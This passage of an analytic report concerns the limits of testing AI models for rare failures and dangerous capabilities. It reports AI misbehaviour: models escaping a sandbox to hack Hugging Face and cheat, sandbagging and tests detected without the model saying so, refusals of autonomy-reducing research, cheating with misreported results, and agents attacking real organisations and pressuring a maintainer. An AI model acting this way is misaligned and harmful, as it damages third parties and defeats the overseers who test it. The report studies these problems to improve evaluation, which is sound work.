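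Developers' reports often leave the number of trials unclear. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results in companies' documents. OpenAI's example came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly in the rule of three. A reported "0%" with no number of trials is worse, since it may be a small rate rounded down. The examples were chosen because they contained zero or near-zero results, so they don't show how common these reporting practices are.

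A model that passes a test on one prompt can still, in rare cases, fail on the same prompt, because its answer may differ next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

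Some of that increase may come from false alarms by the AI judge that graded the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one in a batch of 10,000 harmless answers about 63% of the time. But the same judge flagged only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase.

With fewer repetitions, the effect is smaller but still noticeable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt about 7.5% of the time.

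### Severe tests and positive controls

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would very probably have failed the test had it been false. Severity depends on both the claim and the test, so one result can be a severe test of a modest claim and a weak test of a bolder one. In the earlier example, a model had no failures on 520 prompts. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100 or higher, it would have failed at least once with a probability of 99.5% or more, so the claim that it fails less than once in 100 prompts has passed a severe test. The claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 prompts has not, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have had only a 41% chance of failing at least once.

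Identical passes can come from tests of different severity. Two laboratories might each report that Heron failed 40 out of 40 attacks. The first laboratory had also tested a model known to be able to break into such networks, and it succeeded in half of its attempts. If Heron were equally capable, and the attempts were independent, its chance of failing all 40 would have been less than one in a trillion. In the second laboratory, the same known-capable model succeeded only once in 40 attempts, perhaps because a tool was badly set up. An equally capable Heron would have had about a 36% chance of failing all 40.

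The known attacker is a positive control, like the pulses of energy that physicists fed into their gravitational-wave detectors. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch these models. She argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without that number. This seems right for dangerous-capability evaluations, where a faulty test and a harmless model produce the same score. But a control shows only that the test can detect the ability in the control. Heron may have the same ability but need different prompts or tools to show it.

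Testers also need to know how often the test wrongly flags a safe model. Kaur gives an invented example in which experts run five separate campaigns to get harmful output from a model, and all five fail. In one version, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so the five failures divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 59,049. In the other version, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, and the same five failures divide the odds by only about eight. Five failures in a row would be extremely unlikely for either kind of model in this second version, so the most likely explanation may be that something in the test is broken.

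### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers encountered the limits of clean results decades ago, when they began to put software in charge of aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testers could conclude if a program had run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier opinion about it. The probability that the program survives another t hours is then

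t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Testers would have to watch a program run perfectly for a billion hours before they could give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

Running many copies of a system at once doesn't make it practical to test for very rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

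Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later fixes improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a military-style command and control program. Early on, the total test time was about 22 times the average time between failures that the program had reached. After 130 failures, the ratio was about 70.

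Littlewood and Strigini conclude that confidence in such low failure rates has to come mostly from what people had good reason to believe before the test. They found the other available evidence, such as a developer's good record, too weak to fill the gap. If a developer's last ten products had all met the standard and nothing else were known, the chance that the next one would meet it too would be 11 in 12. Practitioners have since largely accepted their point. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that such reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

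AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and don't have to wait for real flights. Butler and Finelli make an exception for such systems. If a system handles one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, confirming even one-in-a-billion reliability could take about 16 months. They also warn that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, which is also true of many AI answers.

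But popular AI products also get far more use than any aircraft. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion prompts a day, and its developer wants 95% confidence that it will cause no more than one disaster a year on average. By the 3N rule, the developer needs more than a trillion clean trials, or three years of the chatbot's traffic. Many harms are tolerable at a much higher rate, and ordinary testing can confirm that a system stays below that rate, but no series of clean trials will be long enough to rule out disasters that must almost never happen.

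### Measuring and forecasting rare failures

Testers can get more out of a limited budget if they record how close the model came to failing instead of only whether it failed. One approach is to make failures artificially common and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more willing to give harmful answers. They collected its answers and weighted each harmful one by

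(probability of the answer from the original model) / (probability of the answer from the altered model)

Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate from the answers of an altered version that fails more often. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular failing answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Researchers were able to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers this way, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for similar accuracy. The technique requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on small models that answered single questions without reasoning first.

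Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used the effects of safety training to estimate how often models make rare mistakes. One of their models, a version of Qwen3-8B, was given extra training to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically turned up no mistakes either before or after the training, so testers couldn't tell whether it had helped. Reichherzer and colleagues worked out how the training had changed the probability of each next token, then reversed and exaggerated that change until mistakes became common. They used those mistakes to estimate the rates for the original models. With about 1,000 graded answers, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured directly. The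 method requires the model from both before and after the training, which outsiders often can't get.

Estimates are less dependable for still rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on tiny models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated the probability as zero, which is another way to get a falsely clean result. Another method tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu consider the better error for an audit of catastrophic risks.

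These methods measure how often a model fails on prompts the testers already have. Customers will send other prompts, and small changes in wording can greatly change how often the model fails. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small model, would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million times. For the worst of 25 innocent rewordings of the question, they estimated 19%.

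Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test set. Their method works as follows:

1. For each test prompt, measure p, the probability that the model gives the bad answer.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line.
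4. Extend the line. With 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest is roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt, and the line predicts the score of a one-in-100,000 prompt.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment with freely written answers, the method predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and was right in 75% of cases.

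The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest that the forecasts could extend to billions of prompts, but they never checked them on a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test.

Later checks have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates of p, and it matched the outcome well. However, the check was easy because they used about 2,300 prompts to predict the worst of about 5,400, and both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

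Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, gave the method a harder test. They used real messages to chatbots that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They point to two assumptions that can fail. The highest scores may not continue in a straight line, and a small test set may contain none of the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. A test set can miss that kind even when testers choose prompts at random from real use, and the scores of the other prompts may not show that it is missing.

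Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits. On the toxic messages, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third and hardly changed the model's other behaviour. They warn that a model trained this way could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by moving the harmful part to later in its reply. They therefore recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

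## Can a failure to draw out a dangerous capability show that it is absent?

With more trials, Heron's developer could estimate more precisely how often the model breaks into the simulated network when the developer's own engineers set up the model. The trials would not show how often it would succeed for an attacker with better tools or better prompts. The claim that Heron cannot carry out a serious cyberattack covers every way of using it, but its 40 failures come from only one.

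It is much easier to show that Heron can break in, because one reproducible break-in proves it. In a second 2024 paper, *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A success still needs checking, since the model may have cheated or memorised the answer, but a tester can do that by going through the record of one run. To confirm that a failure shows inability, the tester would have to rule out that any better, untried attempt would have succeeded.

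Developers still conclude that particular models lack dangerous abilities, and often they are probably right. Safety researchers call this reasoning an inability argument. It needs four premises:

1. The test tasks stand for the danger, so a model that fails them could not cause the harm.
2. The testers' elicitation came close to the best that an attacker could manage.
3. The model did not underperform on purpose.
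4. A safety margin covers whatever the testers missed.

Barnett and Thiergart object that developers' safety plans tend to skip these steps and treat a model's failure on the tasks as a sign that it is safe to release.

### Do the tasks stand for the danger?

An inability argument works only if causing the harm requires the ability to do the test task, which may be just one necessary step. It fails if a route to the harm bypasses the task, such as emailing employees to trick them into giving up their passwords, which Heron does well.

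Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to rule out such routes for human attackers if they understand the attackers' methods as well as the attackers do. They see no way to rule them out for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would think of.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment while taking a cybersecurity test, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. They got out through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat. A tester who counted only the problems they solved honestly could have badly underestimated their abilities. The guide also cites a timeline according to which, weeks earlier, models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible,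 and failing such tasks is not evidence that a model lacks a capability.

Tests can also overstate the danger when the task is only a small part of it. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.) But when 153 people tried multistage work in a laboratory, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed it. This is somewhat reassuring, though a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and it tested models from mid-2025.

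CSIS recommends asking how much a model adds to what a particular person or organisation can already do. An inability argument therefore has to specify which attackers it covers. A model that is no use to a novice may still save a well-equipped laboratory months of work, so tests with novices can't show that it is harmless when experts use it.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and the best anyone could get from it. People can raise a model's performance in several ways without training a new one from scratch.

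A better scaffold lets the model run its own code, read the error messages and keep notes, so an early mistake no longer ruins a long task. Extra computation lets it reason for longer or compare several solutions before choosing one. Further training can teach it to use a new tool or remove its tendency to refuse.

Repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances even if the model gets no better. After Heron's 40 failures, a success rate of up to about 7% is still plausible. At that rate, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of getting in at least once. Repetition only helps attackers who can keep trying after a failure and can tell when they have succeeded. A hacker knows when a password works but may set off an alarm on the second try, and someone with 30 AI-written laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

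In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated the "compute-equivalent gain" of such techniques, meaning how many times more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. For example, if a new way of prompting raises a score from 40% to 55%, and reaching 55% without it would have required five times as much training computation, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

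These figures came from published benchmark results rather than new experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. Developers have since built many of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into their products, which may leave less for outsiders to add.

Results from 2026 are narrower, but Astra scored very differently at different effort settings, which suggests that the gap can still be large. Adding a memory helped Fable 5 much more than Opus 4.8, so testers can't measure how much a technique helps one model and assume it will help the next equally.

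Whether testers have done enough to draw out a capability depends partly on the threat. For misuse by outsiders, Barnett and Thiergart accept that elicitation may be adequate, because testers can have a large advantage. They can fine-tune a version of the model without safety training for the task, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. When the threat is the model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart say, testers have no human attacker to outdo and must get close to the true limit of the model's abilities. The two think it is unclear how anyone could show that testers had done so.

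That standard may be too strict in some cases, because a model that starts to misbehave inside a company has at first only the tools and computing budget the company gave it, and testers can reproduce those. But a capable model can write itself a better scaffold, as the Hugging Face break-in makes easier to believe, so its starting tools don't reliably limit what it can do.

### Underperformance on purpose

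Better elicitation may not reveal a capability if the model is deliberately performing worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing a reference model known to have the capability doesn't rule this out either, because it only shows that the test works on a model that isn't sandbagging.

When the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it looked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it had an AI system review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out while working, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also detected many cases of cheating, which is mildly reassuring because it shows that the method could catch some kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. This evidence depends on OpenAI answering accurately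 and on GPT-5 writing down the reasoning that matters. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that this evidence also comes from evaluations, and a model that was good at hiding its abilities might hide them there too. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

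### What a safety margin can cover

A defender of inability arguments can reply that developers don't need to find a model's exact limit. They can try hard to elicit its abilities, set a threshold well below the level they consider dangerous, and add protections when a model reaches it. An attacker who gets somewhat more out of the model than the testers did still won't be able to use it to cause serious harm. This is a reasonable way to handle the difference between what testers and attackers can elicit when the concern is misuse, where even Barnett and Thiergart think good elicitation is possible.

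The margin between a model's measured capability and the dangerous level has to be larger than any gain attackers could add. On Davidson and colleagues' scale, a developer who allowed for a fivefold gain would have underestimated most of the techniques they reviewed. Two fivefold gains would make a 25-fold gain if they combined perfectly, but techniques often overlap, so the total would usually be smaller. The developer also has to know where the dangerous level is, which is harder to estimate than the model's capability because no one can safely find out how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe.

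A safety margin can make up for testers drawing out only 70% of what Heron could do on the right tasks. It can't make up for testing the wrong tasks, because a model may be far below the threshold for breaking into networks and far above the one for deceiving employees. Similarly, the safety factor of three for the Challenger's O-rings couldn't make up for the wrong test. A margin also doesn't help much against sandbagging, since a model that can control its score can keep it below any threshold.

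### When a model passes every task

An inability argument depends on the model failing the test. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test is saturated. The results can still show that the model is at least as capable as the hardest task requires, but not how much more capable it is or how close it has come to being dangerous.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 test tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. With five tasks, one extra success changes the pass rate by 20 percentage points. METR therefore called its measurements in that range unstable and stopped giving precise estimates for models above 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range.

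In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find an upper bound on the capabilities of the next model, Mythos 5, by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that these tasks could not provide a bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model had occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. Its overall improvement also seemed to follow the existing trend. This judgement is sensible, but it is an expert opinion based on a few observed weaknesses and a trend, and METR said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

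By September, METR's own tests were a minor part of its evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on trends, earlier models and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It had ten working days to run a few tests itself. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

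Saturating a test of dangerous capabilities doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole research process, and making research progress faster are three different things. He expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify well enough to delegate. If he is right, a model could pass every research task that testers can write and still be unable to do research without people. But the developer could no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, and would have to argue instead that the tasks don't capture everything research requires.

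### Anthropic's reports on automated research

Anthropic has had to make this change in public. One danger it tracks is that AI systems will automate research, including AI research, and speed it up so much that people can't keep control of the results.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the evidence inadequate. Part of the argument rested on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, but the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

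METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. Evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release persuaded METR that the risk was very low. This included METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The absence of such reports is weak evidence in the first week, but it gets stronger as more people try to get the most out of the model, because together they try far more approaches than one team of testers could.

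By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's models cross the new threshold when Anthropic sees or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of the research is plausibly the cause. The threshold concerns the company's research as a whole, so a model's failures on a set of tasks can't show that the company is below it.

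The August report stated that Anthropic had not reached this threshold, but with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The evidence on its newest models was mixed. Mowshowitz estimated that Model 2, which the company kept for internal use, was only about a month of ordinary progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of capability. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz found the new threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He worries more broadly that companies will reword a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

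In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both findings can be true because Anthropic set the threshold as an early warning, below the level where it expects catastrophe.

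METR had also spent months studying the pace of Anthropic's research with unusual access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate's uncertainty range, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, is too wide to establish whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

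Outsiders can't settle the matter from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even with full access, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

An early warning is useful only if people recognise it in time to act. Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold by 15 July, and METR's review appeared 16 weeks later. If progress had doubled in speed, those 16 weeks used up as much of the safety margin as 32 weeks would have at the old pace.

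## What does good behaviour show if the system may know it is being tested?

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, the case for the model's safety has to rest partly on how it behaves when it has the chance. Heron, the invented model, left the confidential files alone in all 1,000 of its simulated office jobs. A model that never opens such files would have this record, but so would one that leaves them alone only when something about the job suggests a test.

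Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Some models state this recognition in their answers or written reasoning, while in others it appears only in the network's internal activity. The term means only that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary work, not that the model is conscious.

### Two models with the same record

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar puzzle. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones nobody examines before the date are blue. Examining another thousand emeralds before then wouldn't show which claim is true, because each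 would fit both.

Goodman's answer was that people rightly prefer words like "green", which have a long history of use in successful predictions. Nobody worries about grue emeralds, because no known process makes a stone's colour depend on when someone looks at it. That reassurance is weaker for an AI model, because training can teach it to respond differently to different text, and the text of a test may contain clues that it is a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

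Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, puts the problem formally. A model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action it might take:

π(a | x, r)

Here a is the action, x is the model's task, and r is the "regime", either evaluation or deployment. Testers see only x and a, and only under evaluation. Two policies can behave identically under evaluation and differ in any way in deployment, so no finite number of tests will distinguish them.

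A model can't directly observe r, whether it is being evaluated or deployed, so it has to infer it from cues such as odd formatting or unusual tools. Santos-Grueiro calls this "regime leakage" and derives an upper limit on the damage it can do. If the harm from any one action is bounded, a model's behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment only to the extent that its internal representations carry information about r when it chooses an action. With no such information, its behaviour is the same in both. But a model may carry a lot of information about r and never use it, so the presence of that information doesn't show that its behaviour differs.

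Imperfect recognition would not protect a model that misbehaves often. Suppose that a model opens confidential files in 10% of the jobs that it takes for real, never does so in a job that it recognises as a test, and recognises a share s of the test jobs. Its chance of passing all 1,000 is

[1 − 0.1 × (1 − s)]¹⁰⁰⁰

This chance is about one in 23,000 if s is 90%, 37% if s is 99%, and 90% if s is 99.9%. Heron's clean record is strong evidence against a model that spots nine tests in ten, but almost no evidence against one that spots nearly all of them. The calculation treats the jobs as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If every simulated job featured the same implausible company, a model that noticed it once would probably notice it every time.

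### How often models recognise tests

Concern about this grew in autumn 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic and two outside testers found the model much better than earlier ones at recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the testers, Apollo Research, could not rule out that this ability partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic maintained that the model was safe but took the finding as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

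Developers can't easily train this recognition away. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run from which researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested. Stated awareness of being tested still rose during the run. The speaker expects the same result for anyone who trains modern models by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks.

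Models may also suspect a test most often in the scenarios where that suspicion makes the results least reliable. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the spring 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from 2026, adds that tools for examining a model's internal activity showed Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Counts of test awareness based on what models write are therefore probably too low.

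### AISI's test of research sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tried to build tests that models would mistake for real work. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, where quietly doing bad work could make later models less safe. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 wrote the human user's messages and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

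The researchers varied the purpose of the work, such as reducing self-preserving behaviour in a model or just improving its mathematics. They also varied the type of research task, whether the model under study was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researchers know the work hasn't been done. But it also limits what the test can show, since nobody learns how carefully the model would have done the work if it had agreed.

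To measure realism, Souly and colleagues collected real sessions in which AISI staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They summarised the tasks, reran them in the simulation, then showed models a real session next to a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. The early Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% correct, while most of the models did worse than chance. GPT-5 was not included in this comparison. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, so differences in style between models may have misled the others.

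The simulation was less convincing when it gave the model a chance to commit sabotage. Every model that judged these sessions found them more test-like than the real ones. The setting was realistic, but the task itself still aroused suspicion. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work, and a well-informed model has reason to doubt that they do. If models did get such tasks in real use, they would presumably find them just as suspicious, and the test would still be a fair guide. This argument holds only for tasks that are as common in real use as in the test.

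The early Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. But when researchers asked both models to identify the sabotage tests, the early Opus 4.5 did slightly better. A model can evidently mention tests half as often as another and still be at least as good at spotting them.

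The simulation could also return to an earlier point and try again if the model said it suspected a test. This produces more believable conversations, but it might select for ones where the model suspects a test and doesn't say so. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be small for current models.

They describe their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage research. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, or might wait for a trigger that the tests didn't include. They tried a limited set of scenarios and didn't test for any route to harm other than sabotaging research. AISI has since expanded the tests and applied them to four later Claude models.

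### Telling a model that it is under test

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. One way to check is to compare the model's behaviour with and without an announcement that it is being tested. The pseudonymous researcher peralice made this comparison in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), using a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. One version of the prompt began with a sentence announcing a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, and the other left that sentence out.

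| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone who ran only the announced version would see Fable 5.2 cheat far less than Fable 5.1. Without the announcement, Fable 5.2 still cheated less, but by a much smaller factor.

This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice picked the sentence because it had looked the most revealing in earlier work. Peralice originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid" in the post's title, but changed the title after a comment from Tim Hua and was no longer sure that the description was true. The figures stayed in the post. The sentence may instead work as a hint about what the user wants. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects far less often when its instructions forbade using the internet, and that would not normally be called pretending. Either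 way, people who leave the sentence out will get more cheating than the announced test suggests.

Fable 5.2 also did very well on a larger set of honeypots, cheating in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. At first peralice took the few flagged runs for grading errors, because the model's accounts of its solutions sounded honest, but the numbers in those accounts differed from the ones in its code. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose flaws were accidental. Overall, it seemed to peralice that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, the honeypot results make the improvement look larger than it is. One programming task is not enough to establish that, but more comparisons between honeypots and tasks with accidental flaws would be useful.

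Anthropic's figures suggest that its models are increasingly aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card (the developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. For each transcript in the behavioural audit, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness was linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

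The finding that awareness affected 43% of transcripts doesn't show whether the model made better or worse choices than it otherwise would have. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The complaint is reasonable, because without the direction a reader can't tell whether to raise or lower an estimate of the model's misbehaviour in use.

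### When cyber tests reached real people

A model may behave better if it suspects that it is being tested. Several incidents in 2026 suggest that it can also behave worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found that three models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations. In August it discovered a fourth incident that the first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

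All four incidents happened during hacking exercises against fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Mythos 5 then got into a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model attacked outside systems but stopped when it worked out that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 first tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and the model went on to break into other people's systems.

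UK AISI had a similar incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, in which testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

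Nine in 43, or 21%, isn't a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's usual rate. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no permitted solution. UK AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

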